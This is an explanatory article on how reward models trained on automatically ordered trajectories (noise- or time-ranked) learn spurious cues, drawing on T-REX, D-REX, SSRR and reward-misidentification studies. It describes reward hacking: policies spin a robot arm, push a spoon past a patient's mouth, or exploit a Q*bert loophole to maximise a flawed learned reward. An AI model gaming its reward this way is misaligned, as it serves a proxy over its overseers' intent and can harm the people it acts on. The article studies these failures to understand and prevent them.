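# Spurious cues that reward models learn from automatically ordered trajectories

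## How a reward is learned from trajectories that no person ranked

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns a task by trial and error. At each time step, the agent observes a state, such as the joint angles of a simulated robot or the last four frames of a video game, and picks an action. The agent's policy, usually a neural network, maps states to actions. A trajectory is the record of one attempt, with its states in order and often its actions too. A reward function assigns a number to each state. The sum of those numbers along a trajectory is its return, and training changes the policy to increase the return.

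For many tasks, nobody knows how to write a good reward function. Inverse reinforcement learning infers one from demonstrations, trajectories in which a person or a program attempts the task. The classical methods look for a reward under which the demonstrations are close to optimal. This works if the demonstrator is good, but otherwise it limits the agent to the demonstrator's level. Ranked demonstrations offer a way past this limit. Given trajectories sorted from worst to best, one can fit a reward function, called a reward model, that accounts for the order, and hope that it gives even higher rewards to behavior better than the best example.

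People can rank trajectories, but this takes time and they make mistakes. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, paid crowd workers to compare pairs of Atari gameplay videos. The majority vote agreed with the true score on 88% of pairs in Breakout but only 59% in the racing game Enduro, where guessing would give 50%.

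A rule can rank trajectories without human labelers, for example by placing those with less random noise above those with more, or later attempts above earlier ones. Such rules can easily produce as many pairs as needed. But they also sort trajectories by anything else that changes with noise or time, such as episode length or what is visible on the screen, and a reward model may learn to score those features instead of the quality of the behavior.

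### The ranking loss

Brown, Goo and colleagues called their method T-REX, for Trajectory-ranked Reward EXtrapolation. A network gives every state s a reward r(s). Write R(A) for the sum of r(s) over the states of trajectory A. For a pair in which B ranks above A, the model's probability that B is the better one is

P = exp R(B) / (exp R(A) + exp R(B))

and the loss is −log P, with the natural logarithm, added up over all pairs. This is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, with summed rewards as the strengths of the two contestants.

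Suppose trajectories A and B have three states each, and B is ranked higher. The current network gives the states of A the rewards 0.2, 0.1 and 0.3, so R(A) = 0.6, and the states of B the rewards 0.5, 0.4 and 0.7, so R(B) = 1.6. The predicted probability that B ranks above A is then P = 4.95 / (1.82 + 4.95) = 0.73, and the loss, −ln P, is 0.31. If the two returns were swapped, P would be 0.27 and the loss 1.31. If they were equal, the loss would be 0.69. If one training step raises the reward of every state in B by 0.1 and lowers that of every state in A by 0.1, the gap between the returns grows from 1.0 to 1.6, P rises to 0.83 and the loss falls to 0.18.

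The step in this example is uniform because the loss depends on the rewards only through two sums, one for each trajectory. The gradient of the loss therefore has the same size for every state (here 0.27, which is 1 − P), with opposite signs for A and B, so one pair doesn't show which moment made B better. The reward model has to learn that from many pairs, and whatever keeps appearing in the higher-ranked trajectories ends up with a high reward.

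Twelve demonstrations make only 66 pairs, too few to train a neural network, so T-REX trains on snippets of them. For most of the Atari games, Brown and colleagues cut 6,000 pairs of snippets, each 50 to 100 observations long. Each snippet takes the rank of its trajectory, regardless of how well the agent was playing at that moment, so some labels are wrong. Brown and colleagues also required the snippet from the better game to start no earlier than the snippet from the worse one. Without that rule, the uneventful start of a good game could rank above the end of a bad one. The rule improved results, but it also pushes the reward model towards scoring later parts of a game higher.

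*TROFI* (2025) applies the T-REX approach to learning from a fixed dataset. Like T-REX, it uses partial trajectories, but it starts them at random time steps.

### Where the order comes from

The loss works the same way whatever produced the ranking. The two rules tested most thoroughly on games and simulated robots rank trajectories by the amount of noise in the policy or by the point in the agent's training at which it produced them. In video, the order of the frames can serve as the ranking, as in *Rank2Reward* (2024), which fits a score that rises along each expert recording. For text, the rule can rank an answer from a stronger language model or a better prompt above one from a weaker model or a worse prompt.

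The noise rule comes from *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019). The paper's method, D-REX (Disturbance-based Reward EXtrapolation), generates ranked data from a few unranked demonstrations.

1. Clone the demonstrator. Behavioral cloning fits a policy by supervised learning: given the state, predict the demonstrator's action. The demonstrators here were partly trained agents, which supplied one 1,000-step trajectory per robot task and ten demonstrations per Atari game.
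2. Choose a noise schedule. The noise level ε is the probability that a random action replaces the clone's own choice. For Atari the levels were 1.0, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.02; for the robot tasks there were 20, evenly spaced from 0 to just under 1.
3. Roll out the noisy clones. Twenty games at each Atari level, or five runs at each robot level, give 100 trajectories per task.
4. Label the pairs. Of two trajectories with different ε, the one with less noise ranks higher. Trajectories from the same level count as equal. On the robot tasks the authors threw out pairs whose levels differed by less than 0.3.
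5. Train the reward model with the T-REX loss on snippets. For Atari this meant 40,000 pairs, with the score and similar displays masked out of the picture, and with the same rule about starting times.
6. Train a new policy on the learned reward, using a standard reinforcement learning algorithm called Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO).

On Atari, the ranking also included a few do-nothing trajectories at the bottom. The demonstrators were agents that had trained on the true reward and were selected for middling skill, but the true reward was not used to produce the labels.

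### How well the noise ordering worked

The final policies, which were also graded on the true reward, beat the best demonstration on eight of nine tasks. The gain was 77% on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, and 418% on HalfCheetah, a simulated runner. The HalfCheetah gain was so large partly because the demonstration was poor, with a return of 188 against 973 for the new policy. On Atari the average gain was 39%, excluding Q\*bert, where the policy exploited a known loophole worth nearly unlimited points.

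The results behind that average vary widely by game. In Beam Rider, the policy scored 7,220, more than triple the best demonstration's 2,216. In Seaquest, the gain over the best demonstration was 11%. In Pong, the one failure, the best demonstration won by 14 points and the new policy lost by 9.5 on average.

These results were striking in 2019 for a method that ranked trajectories without scores or human preferences. But each is the best of three training runs, so they overstate typical performance, and on Hopper the standard deviation (1,574) was three quarters of the mean (2,072). Generative adversarial imitation learning, an older method that doesn't rank trajectories, did better on Hopper, with 2,700. Brown and colleagues did check one obvious shortcut, rewarding the agent simply for staying alive, and found that D-REX beat it in every Atari game except Pong.

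### How well the time ordering worked

The T-REX experiments tested time ordering on three simulated walking tasks. Brown and colleagues trained a PPO agent on each task with the true reward, saved its policy after every five training steps, and recorded one 1,000-step trajectory from each saved version. They grouped the weakest trajectories into overlapping stages (the worst 9, 12 and 24 for HalfCheetah) and trained two rewards on each stage, one with the trajectories sorted by true return and the other with them sorted by when the agent produced them. The table gives the distance that policies trained on these rewards covered, averaged over 25 trials.

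| Task and stage | Best demonstration | Sorted by true return | Sorted by time |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah 1 | 12.52 | 46.90 | 51.39 |
| HalfCheetah 2 | 44.98 | 61.56 | 54.90 |
| HalfCheetah 3 | 89.87 | 143.40 | 154.67 |
| Hopper 1 | 3.70 | 15.13 | 10.66 |
| Hopper 2 | 5.40 | 10.10 | 11.41 |
| Hopper 3 | 7.95 | 15.80 | 11.17 |
| Ant 1 | 1.56 | 4.93 | 5.55 |
| Ant 2 | 54.64 | 7.34 | 1.28 |

Sorting by time beat the best demonstration in seven of eight rows, and beat sorting by true return in four. This is a good result for a rule that takes no extra work, but the researchers had used the true return to pick which trajectories to sort for each stage.

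Ant, a four-legged robot, is the exception. In Stage 2, which used the worst 40 trajectories, the best demonstration covered 54.64 units, but the policy trained on the time-ordered reward barely moved, covering 1.28. Time ordering does not fully explain the failure, since the true ranking of the same trajectories led to only 7.34 units. The authors linked the failure to a learned reward that correlated less well with the true reward on Ant than on the other robots. The trajectories did contain something to learn, since a baseline that imitated the best demonstration covered 26.56 units.

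A time ordering must contain some mistakes, because a learning agent sometimes performs worse than it did earlier. A separate test on Hopper partly explains why these mistakes did so little damage elsewhere. Brown and colleagues started from the true ranking and swapped neighboring trajectories at random, and T-REX performed well until about 15% of the pairs were wrong. But random swaps are the mildest kind of error, because they have no direction and largely cancel over many pairs. A rule that misplaces one kind of trajectory does so every time, and tolerance for random swaps is not evidence that T-REX tolerates such systematic errors.

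### Does more noise mean worse behavior?

D-REX relies on the premise that, on average, behavior gets steadily worse as ε grows. Brown and colleagues supported it with a calculation and measurements.

The calculation counts bad actions. Let β be the probability that the clone picks the optimal action, and T the number of steps. With many actions to choose from, a random one is almost never optimal, so the noisy policy acts optimally only when no random action intervenes (probability 1 − ε) and the clone gets it right (probability β). The expected number of suboptimal actions is then

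T × (1 − β(1 − ε)).

A clone that is right 60% of the time over 1,000 steps makes, on average, 400 suboptimal moves without noise, 700 at a noise level of ε = 0.5 and 1,000 at ε = 1. In long trajectories the actual count stays close to the average, so a run with much more noise will rarely make fewer suboptimal moves than a run with less.

The derivation assumes a single optimal action in each state, a β that is the same in every state, and states that are independent of each other. The independence assumption is false in any sequential task, as the paper acknowledges, because one mistake can take the agent to states the clone has never encountered. To address this, the paper uses a known result on imitation learning, which bounds the noisy policy's extra cost at T²(1 − β(1 − ε)). This upper bound grows with the noise, but the true cost need not. A count of suboptimal actions also doesn't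 measure return, since one wrong step at a cliff edge can lower the return more than a hundred wasted steps on flat ground. The main text announces a proof that performance falls from each noise level to the next with high probability, but the appendix proves a weaker result.

The measurements are stronger evidence. On all nine tasks, the clone's average return fell almost monotonically as ε increased, until it matched that of random play. But these are averages over 5 or 20 runs at each value of ε, whereas the labels apply to individual trajectories and, in training, to snippets of them.

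Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2020), in *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression*, made the same measurement on a broader set of five Atari games, five robot tasks and three learning algorithms. A sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that only rises or only falls, fitted the relation between noise and performance almost perfectly (average R² of 0.996). This supports the premise that performance falls with noise, though in a favorable case, because they used fully trained policies rather than clones of poor players. They object that D-REX uses the order of the noise levels but ignores their size.

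The paper states a theorem about three trajectories with rising noise, whose returns are r₁, r₂ and r₃ from cleanest to noisiest. Two terms of the loss contain r₂. One pushes it below r₁ and the other pushes it above r₃, so if r₁ and r₃ are fixed, the terms balance at r₂ = (r₁ + r₃)/2. This value doesn't depend on the middle trajectory's noise level, so levels of 0%, 50% and 100% lead to the same spacing as levels of 0%, 1% and 100%. The average R² was 0.812 for the relation the paper attributes to D-REX.

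The theorem is correct, but the example overstates its force by assuming that the three returns can be set independently. A real reward model scores states, and a trajectory with 1% noise passes through nearly the same states as one with none, so the model can hardly give it a return halfway between those of the noiseless trajectory and random play.

Chen and colleagues' own method, SSRR, first estimates a rough reward and policy by adversarial training, then adds noise to that policy. It fits a sigmoid to the estimated returns and trains the final reward to reproduce the curve's value at each noise level. They reported correlations with the true reward of 0.94 on HalfCheetah, 0.94 on Hopper and 0.97 on Ant. The corresponding table gives 0.85, −0.02 and 0.62 for D-REX. The introduction gives D-REX's correlation on Hopper as 0.80, but the table lists that figure for trajectories from an adversarially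 trained policy, not from a clone.

The paper's most useful finding is that how the trajectories were generated mattered at least as much as the loss. On Hopper, when SSRR had to learn from the clone's trajectories, its correlation was −0.05, as bad as D-REX's. Both methods worked once the trajectories came from a better policy. On Ant, with trajectories from the policy that SSRR prefers, D-REX's correlation fell to 0.20 while SSRR's reached 0.97. The same noise ordering could produce a good reward from one set of trajectories and a bad one from another.

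Policies trained on the two rewards also differed in performance. On HalfCheetah, the policy trained on SSRR's reward scored 2,853 and the one trained on D-REX's scored 1,619, while the single demonstration scored 1,085. For both methods, Chen and colleagues picked the best of five reward models by its correlation with the true reward, which can't be done on a task where no true reward is available.

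In *SPLASH!*, Crowley, Serlin and colleagues (2025) still used D-REX as their baseline and ranked trajectories by noise. They objected that SSRR's fixed curve shape could introduce bias. Their task was capture-the-flag between teams of two simulated boats. They cloned a policy from human players' high-level choices (attack, guard, retreat) and ran 100 games at each of four noise levels from 0.5 to 1. Because they did not trust noise alone, they kept a pair only if the less noisy game had at least as good a score and outcome as the noisier one. This makes the ordering more reliable but less automatic, because someone must define a score.

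With the same clone, noise levels and number of pairs, the D-REX reward deviated much more from the true returns, and it did not clearly reflect captures won or lost over the course of a game. Crowley and colleagues had also changed several other things, so this result alone does not show that the noise rule was at fault. They attributed part of the problem to the rule about snippet starting times. When two games are both lost and one is noisier, D-REX can rank the end of the less noisy game, when the score is already low, above the opening of the noisier game, when nothing has yet gone wrong. They left training a policy on the new reward to future work.

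Most recently, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) questioned the premise itself. In *Imitating the Imperfect*, a paper on learning from demonstrators of mixed and unknown skill, they wrote that the steady decline in performance with noise "may not hold in more complex domains". They did not test this or compare their own method with D-REX. They made a stronger point about a different method, which is that real demonstrators tend to fail in structured ways, such as lacking one particular skill, rather than acting randomly overall. The lowest-ranked trajectories in D-REX contain the clone's own mistakes plus random actions, so the reward model is trained on few failures that look competent.

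Even when quality falls as noise increases, a reward model may learn something other than quality from the ordering. Brown and colleagues reasoned that features more common in noisy trajectories are probably bad, features more common in clean ones are probably good, and features equally common at every noise level are probably irrelevant to the true reward and can be ignored. This reasoning works for irrelevant features that noise doesn't affect, but the model still gives weight to irrelevant features that change with noise.

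## What makes a cue spurious, and why test accuracy does not reveal it

When episodes end at the robot's first fall, noisier policies produce shorter episodes. A reward model trained on pairs of trajectories ranked by noise can then get nearly every pair right by rewarding length. Whether length is a spurious cue depends on the task. Longer episodes are better if the robot only has to stay upright, but if it has to carry a cup across the room, it could produce a long episode by standing still and never moving the cup.

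A cue is any feature that helps to predict a trajectory's rank. It is spurious if changing it alone, which statisticians call an intervention, would make the trajectory neither better nor worse. For example, if the robot waits ten seconds before it sets off with the cup, the episode gets longer but the delivery is just as good, so length is a spurious cue when speed doesn't matter. Some features can't be changed alone. A hopping robot can't have a longer episode without staying up longer, so this test doesn't clearly show whether length is spurious for that robot.

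### The causal graph

Spurious cues come from a shared factor. When a rule ranks trajectories by noise level, the noise affects both the quality of the behavior and the length of the episode. Length and quality do not affect each other; they vary together only because noise affects both. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) lists a shared factor, informative about both the inputs and the labels, as the first condition for a spurious correlation. In a time ordering, the shared factor is the agent's stage of training, and in text it is the choice of language model.

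The diagram also has no arrow from quality to rank, whereas quality does influence the answer when a person compares two trajectories. Under an automatic ordering, quality and length are both only evidence about the noise level, and the loss favors whichever is more reliable. A reward model trained on D-REX pairs is in effect a noise detector, and it is a good reward only to the extent that it detects noise through the quality of the behavior. The definition uses quality rather than rank because editing a recorded trajectory never changes the noise level that produced it, so every feature would look irrelevant to rank.

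*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) applies the same idea to rewards for language models. It separates factors that determine an answer's true reward from factors that don't, such as length or stylistic bias, and requires the score to stay the same when only the latter change. It calls this requirement causal invariance.

### Two features that always agree

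Suppose that quality and length are each a single number, and that the reward model adds them up with two weights. In every training pair, the winner leads by 1 in quality and by 1 in length. The gap between the two returns is then the sum of the weights, and the ranking loss depends only on that gap. Every row of this table therefore has the same loss, 0.31.

| Weight on quality | Weight on length | Winner's lead in every training pair | Lead of a trajectory that is worse by 1 and longer by 3 |
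|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 | −0.6 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

Held-out pairs made the same way look just like the training pairs, so all five rewards order every pair correctly, even the last, which puts no weight on quality. Their rankings differ only for trajectories unlike any in the data. With equal weights on quality and length, the trajectory that is worse by 1 but longer by 3 scores 1 higher, since −0.5 + 1.5 = 1. Reinforcement learning searches for such trajectories. Even the reward with a weight of only 0.1 on length fails if the policy can gain more than nine units of length for each unit of quality it loses.

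The gradient is the same for both weights, so gradient descent from zero keeps them equal. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, also favors equal weights, because they have the smallest sum of squares for a given total. But the split depends on the features' units. If the winner led by 10 in length and by 1 in quality, the length weight would grow ten times as fast, and length would account for 100 of every 101 points of the gap.

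A pair in which the better trajectory is shorter can distinguish a reward that puts more weight on quality from one that puts more weight on length. If the winner leads by 1 in quality and trails by 1 in length, a reward orders the pair correctly only if it weights quality more than length. Weights of 0.6 on quality and 0.4 on length meet this condition, but they still score the worse, longer trajectory from the table 0.6 higher than the better one. Ruling out these weights requires a pair in which the better trajectory is shorter by 3.

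Conflicting pairs also help more when they are common. When both weights are 0.5, each ordinary pair raises the length weight by 0.27 and each conflicting pair lowers it by 0.5 (in units of the learning rate), so the length weight keeps rising unless more than 35% of the pairs conflict. Later in training, the ordinary pairs become easy and have less effect, so even a few conflicting pairs eventually outweigh them if training lasts that long.

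Noise injection, which Brown and colleagues called "a form of feature selection", can't select between the two features here, because the winner leads by 1 in both. It can also miss a feature that matters. If the cloned policy never attempts some valuable part of the task, that part is missing at every noise level, so the ordered trajectories give the reward model no evidence of its value.

Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, simulated a similar case. A robot arm faces a red cube and a blue cube and should handle the larger one. In the training scenes, the larger cube was always red for picking and pulling, and always blue for pushing and placing. The trajectories came from policies trained to handle either the larger or the smaller cube, and a rule ranked the trajectory with the larger cube higher, so every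 label was correct. The researchers then swapped the colors. The table shows the percentage of pairs that an ordinary ranking model ordered correctly, averaged over three training runs.

| Task | Numerical input, same colors | Numerical input, swapped | Images, same colors | Images, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick | 98.0 | 54.0 | 83.3 | 16.7 |
| Push | 100.0 | 98.7 | 100.0 | 61.0 |
| Place | 100.0 | 83.0 | 98.0 | 46.0 |
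| Pull | 100.0 | 86.7 | 100.0 | 5.3 |

Guessing would give 50%, so the 5.3% for pulling means that the model scored color almost exclusively, yet its accuracy on pairs with the original colors was perfect. Pushing had the same perfect accuracy but a much smaller drop, so accuracy with the original colors did not predict how far it would fall when the colors changed.

When a single image model learned all four tasks, two with a large red cube and two with a large blue one, its accuracy on swapped colors rose to between 53% and 87%. The conflicting examples helped only partly. The model also received a description of the task, so it could still learn a separate color rule for each task. Training on only the picking and pushing tasks together hardly helped.

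### How this differs from other failures

A reward model can learn a spurious cue even when every label is right, as in the two-feature example. Flipping 15% of those labels at random would stop the gap from growing beyond 1.73, where the predicted probability is 85%, but it would not change the split between quality and length. So T-REX's tolerance of about 15% wrong pairs on Hopper is not evidence that it tolerates spurious cues. That test was also small, since Brown and colleagues used the nine weakest trajectories, which make 36 pairs, and 15% of those is about five.

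Goal misgeneralization is a failure of the policy under a correct reward function. In the video game CoinRun, the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level during training, and agents can learn to run right instead of getting the coin. Training them on levels with the coin elsewhere would correct this behavior. With a spurious cue, the reward function itself is wrong, so training the policy further on that reward reinforces the wrong behavior.

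A third problem is over-optimization of a sound reward. A reward model can weight every feature about right and still overrate some states by chance. Enough optimization leads the policy to those states, and its true return falls while its learned return rises. More training pairs of the same kind reduce these chance errors, but they don't remove a spurious cue because they contain it too. Over-optimization and spurious cues overlap, since strong optimization also pushes a spurious cue far beyond its range in the training data. Hwang and colleagues call this combination "Causal Goodhart", after Goodhart's law, the maxim that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

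### The debate over the definition in language research

Researchers in natural language processing (NLP) have debated what "spurious" means because their datasets contain many annotation artifacts, patterns left by how people made the data. In natural language inference, for example, a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Crowd workers asked to write contradictions often negated the original sentence, so the word "not" is a strong clue to the label.

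*Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021) takes the strictest position, that every correlation between a single feature and the label is spurious in language understanding. It defines a competency problem as one in which all labels are equally likely given any single feature. The word "amazing" usually signals a positive movie review, but it can follow "not" or be sarcastic, so a model that relies on it has learned how often reviewers use the word in each kind of review rather than how sentences express opinions.

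Their account of how artifacts arise is simple enough to calculate. Start with data in which a feature has no connection to either of two labels. Whenever the feature appears with the negative label, the person collecting the data throws the example out with probability r and draws another. The share of positive labels among examples with the feature is then

1 / (2 − r).

If r is 0.5, the share is 67%. The size of the dataset doesn't appear in the formula, so collecting more data in the same way never removes the artifact.

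More data makes artifacts easier to detect. Gardner and colleagues flag a feature if its share of one label exceeds 0.5 + z / (2√n), where n is the number of times the feature occurs and z sets how strict the test is. With z = 5, the threshold is 75% for a feature that occurs 100 times, but only 52.5% for one that occurs 10,000 times. In SNLI, a large natural language inference dataset, the test flagged many common words with only mild correlations, including "for", "to" and "near". Words with strong statistical ties to a label also raised a trained model's probability for that label by 8 to 15 percentage points on average, compared with words that had weak ties.

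The result about more data also applies to automatically ordered trajectories, because a million more noise-ordered pairs would not remove the link between noise and episode length. The statistical test needs more care, because pairs that share trajectories aren't independent. D-REX's 40,000 Atari pairs come from little more than 100 trajectories, so using 40,000 as the sample size would make trivial differences look significant.

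The definition doesn't suit rewards. The true reward on HalfCheetah is mostly forward speed, so speed alone predicts a trajectory's rank, as it should. If speed counted as spurious, the term would no longer distinguish the features that a reward model should ignore.

In *Informativeness and Invariance*, Eisenstein (2022) distinguishes two ideas that the strict definition combines. A feature is informative if it helps to predict the label. The label is invariant to the feature if changing the feature alone never changes the label. Eisenstein's example is an artificial language of restaurant reviews in which pizza tends to get praise and sushi complaints. If 80% of pizza reviews are positive, the word "pizza" is informative, but replacing it with "sushi" in "the pizza was delicious" leaves the review just as positive.

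A word can also affect the label without predicting it by itself. If half of all reviews contain a negation, and equally many positive and negative ones do, then neither "wasn't" nor "delicious" predicts the label by itself, yet changing either word flips the meaning. Eisenstein concludes that the artifacts worth removing are the features that predict the label even though changing them would not change it. Similarly, a spurious cue predicts a trajectory's rank even though changing the cue would not change the trajectory's quality.

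In these terms, noise injection selects informative features but can't test whether they are invariant, because only informativeness can be seen in the data. Eisenstein argues that any meaningful definition of spuriousness requires knowledge of the task. A set of noise-ordered pairs can't show whether length matters, because that depends on what the robot is for, which a person has to decide.

### High test accuracy and poor policies

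*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) provides the most detailed evidence that this happens in learned rewards. Its three main tasks were simulated. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm moves its fingertip to a target. In Feeding, a robot brings a spoonful of food to a patient's mouth. In Itch Scratching, a robot scratches a spot on a person's arm.

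They made the trajectories much as D-REX does, by adding random actions to a policy at six noise levels from 0 to 1. But the policy was an expert trained on the true reward, and they also used the true reward to order the trajectories in each pair. The labels were therefore perfect, so a bad ordering rule can't explain the failures below. They formed all 52,326 possible pairs from 324 trajectories and measured test accuracy on 1,770 pairs from 60 other trajectories. They then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward.

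| Task | Test accuracy of learned reward | Success rate, trained on learned reward | Success rate, trained on true reward | True return, learned reward | True return, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10% | 83% | −42.7 | −5.6 |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% | −27.4 | 128.9 |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% | −47.2 | 248.4 |

The learned rewards gave higher scores to the worse policies, which suggests that poor reinforcement learning alone does not explain the low success rates. On Reacher, the failing policy scored 45.0 and the good one 3.4. Tien and colleagues use the term "reward misidentification" for this combination of low test error and bad behavior after optimization.

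More pairs helped mainly on Feeding, where the success rate was 6% with 780 pairs, 44% with 7,140 and 60% with 52,326. On Reacher, going from 7,140 to 52,326 pairs raised test accuracy slightly, from 96.2% to 96.6%, while the true return fell from −11.9 to −42.7. HalfCheetah was an exception. With the two larger datasets, its learned reward was roughly in line with the true one, probably because the true reward depends mostly on forward speed, which the model received as an input.

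On Reacher, the policy learned to fold the arm and spin it as fast as possible. The true reward depends only on the distance to the target and the size of the actions, but in the training data, states with high angular velocity happened to have slightly higher true reward. The reward model learned a slight positive slope on velocity, which was visible in saliency maps (pictures of how strongly the output responds to each input). At the speeds in the training data, the slope made little difference, and the model correctly ranked trajectories with a folded arm below those that reached the target. Spinning raised the velocity far beyond that range, and the small slope then outweighed everything else. This case corresponds to the row of the earlier table with a weight of 0.1 on length, in a task where the policy can increase the cue freely.

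Test accuracy missed the problem because it measures the reward on states like those in the training data, while the trained policy visits different states. Tien and colleagues showed this on Feeding using the EPIC distance, which measures how far apart two reward functions are on a chosen set of states. They compared a reward trained on labels with some errors to one trained on perfect labels. On the training states, the reward from the faulty labels was closer to the true reward (a distance of 0.136, against 0.165 for the other). On the states visited during reinforcement learning, it was further away (0.164 against 0.130). A developer who compared both models with the true reward on the training states would therefore have picked the wrong one.

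### What made the problem worse

Tien and colleagues varied the inputs and the labels to see which conditions mattered.

- **Distractors.** Reacher's inputs include joint angles, target coordinates and angular velocities, none of which appears directly in the true reward. Removing all of them improved the policy drastically, and performance fell almost in a straight line as more of them stayed in. Removing them didn't help on Feeding.
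- **Label noise.** The researchers simulated people who choose at random between near-equal trajectories, discount early events, skip pairs of bad trajectories, or make mistakes 10% of the time. Policies got much worse while test accuracy stayed high. With the first kind of noise, fewer than 3% of the labels were wrong, and accuracy was at least as high as with perfect labels.
- **Missing features.** When the reward model for Feeding couldn't observe the food, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled what was on it, and succeeded 4% of the time. With all the relevant features it succeeded 97% of the time. A policy with the same limited view, trained on the true reward, succeeded 99% of the time, so the missing information harmed the reward model and not the policy.
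- **Complex features.** A scratch counts only if the tool touches the right spot, has moved far enough since the last contact and doesn't press too hard. The model had all the measurements it needed to work this out but failed to, even with more data or a larger network. Adding an input that simply indicated a successful scratch improved the policy drastically.

The label-noise result seems to conflict with T-REX's tolerance of 15% mislabeled pairs. The tasks are different, and Hopper's reward for moving forward is comparatively simple, which may explain the conflict. The errors may also have fallen on the pairs that could distinguish the cue from quality. When one trajectory has more of the cue but lower quality than another, their true returns are often similar, so a noisy judge may order them incorrectly.

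The success rate on Feeding was also far higher in the missing-features test (97%) than in the main table (60%), though both rewards had access to every relevant feature. Misidentification on that task evidently depended on details of the training setup, so the 60% shouldn't be taken as a fixed property of learning from pairs.

### A relevant feature used in the wrong way

Removing distractors didn't help on the feeding task because the main problem was with a feature that the true reward depends on. One input is the position of the spoon minus the position of the mouth. The true reward penalizes the distance between them, which is the magnitude of this difference. In most trajectories the spoon approached from the front, where the difference along one axis was negative, and the model learned to reward higher signed values.

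In a simplified version with a single axis and the mouth at 0, the true reward is minus the spoon's distance from the mouth. As the spoon moves from −10 to −5 to 0, the true reward is −10, −5 and 0. A reward equal to the signed difference between the spoon's position and the mouth's has the same values, so no test with spoons in front of the face can distinguish the two. At +5, behind the mouth, the true reward is −5 again but the signed reward is +5. The robot therefore moved the spoon past the mouth, towards the back of the patient's head.

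Moving the spoon closer to the mouth does make the trajectory better, so the spoon's position is not a spurious cue. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) makes a distinction that fits this case. Some features are irrelevant, such as the director's name in a movie review. Others are necessary for the right answer but not sufficient, such as the word "not", whose effect depends on the rest of the sentence. The paper defines a feature's probability of necessity as the chance that altering it changes the label, and its probability of sufficiency as the chance that adding it produces the label. An irrelevant feature is low on both, while a word like "not" has high necessity and low sufficiency.

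This objection also applies to Gardner and colleagues, because a model that ignored "not" would be wrong. The harm comes from relying on the word while ignoring its context. Similarly, a reward model needs the spoon's position, but a higher value is better only while the spoon is in front of the mouth.

The definition by intervention still works if we describe the feature more finely, splitting the position into the distance from the mouth and the side of the mouth. With the distance fixed at 5, switching sides leaves the distance term of the true reward at −5 and changes the learned reward from −5 to +5, so only the side is a spurious cue. But somebody has to think of this split, and for a network that works from raw images there may be no obvious way to describe it.

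Features of this kind are also hard to test. A tester can alter an irrelevant feature and check that the score stays the same, but altering a necessary feature should change the score, and the tester also has to vary the context, which adds new difficulties. Joshi and colleagues demonstrated this with pairs of sentences that share most of their words, although the second doesn't follow from the first. A language model got 56% of such pairs right in a test set written for the purpose and 94% in an ordinary dataset. The purpose-written set also required grammar that was rare in training, so its result didn't measure reliance on shared words alone.

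### Confusion in a fixed dataset

Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, studied deliberately planted cues in six small grid-world tasks. They trained an agent to expert level and generated trajectories from three saved versions of it, one nearly random, one intermediate and one expert. They limited low-return trajectories to at most 10% of the data, to imitate real datasets in which people avoid serious failures. The paper refers to human preferences but describes no annotators, so the environment's reward probably determined the order of the trajectories.

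In three of the tasks, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples when the agent moves and settles when it stops. An expert walks to the goal and stops there, so calm water predicts success, although the agent could calm the water by stopping anywhere. In the other three tasks, the position of the goal or the color of the object to fetch is predictable in 90% of the training environments but varies in the test.

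The standard method's results varied widely on a task where the agent had to cross a row of lava, with an average return of 8.7 and a standard deviation of 12.8 over five random seeds. The authors attribute this spread to how often the reward model learned the planted cue instead of the goal. We would expect such variation when two explanations fit equally well and chance decides which one a given run learns. In a separate set of 25 runs, the standard method produced a poor policy in six. The authors' method, which chooses which trajectories to compare and sorts them into a single ranking, reduced this to two, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.08). It also raised the average return on the lava task to 17.7. Every method did badly on the hardest task, going to the correct door.

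The standard method also improved with more data, but slowly. Some runs still failed with 900 pairs, and it took 1,500 pairs for the results to become as consistent as those of the new method, which had used 150 pairs and 300 comparisons in all. This is consistent with the finding that more data leaves an artifact in place. The link between the cue and the rank was just as strong in the larger dataset, but it was never perfect, so the larger dataset also contained more of the rare pairs in which the cue pointed the wrong way. If the ordering rule produces no such pairs, as in the two-feature example, more data doesn't help.

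## Episode length

Unlike most cues, episode length can influence a reward model's scores without the model learning to detect it, because a return is a sum over steps. A network that gives every state the same positive reward scores longer trajectories higher. Whether training encourages such a reward depends on whether the loss compares whole trajectories or excerpts of equal length.

### A constant added to every step

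Split the learned reward into r(s) = q(s) + c, where q(s) varies from state to state and c is the same everywhere. In a neural network, the bias of the output unit can play the part of c. Write Q(A) for the sum of q over trajectory A and T(A) for its number of steps. The return of A is then Q(A) + c·T(A). For a pair in which B ranks higher, the gap that enters the ranking loss is

R(B) − R(A) = Q(B) − Q(A) + c·(T(B) − T(A)).

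Suppose B lasts 800 steps and A lasts 500, and q is zero because the network has learned nothing about individual states. With c = 0.01, the gap is 3, and the predicted probability P that B is better is already 0.95. Training on this pair increases c in proportion to (1 − P)(T(B) − T(A)). For the same P, a lead of 300 steps therefore raises c 300 times as much as a lead of one step, so c grows fast if the better trajectories are usually longer.

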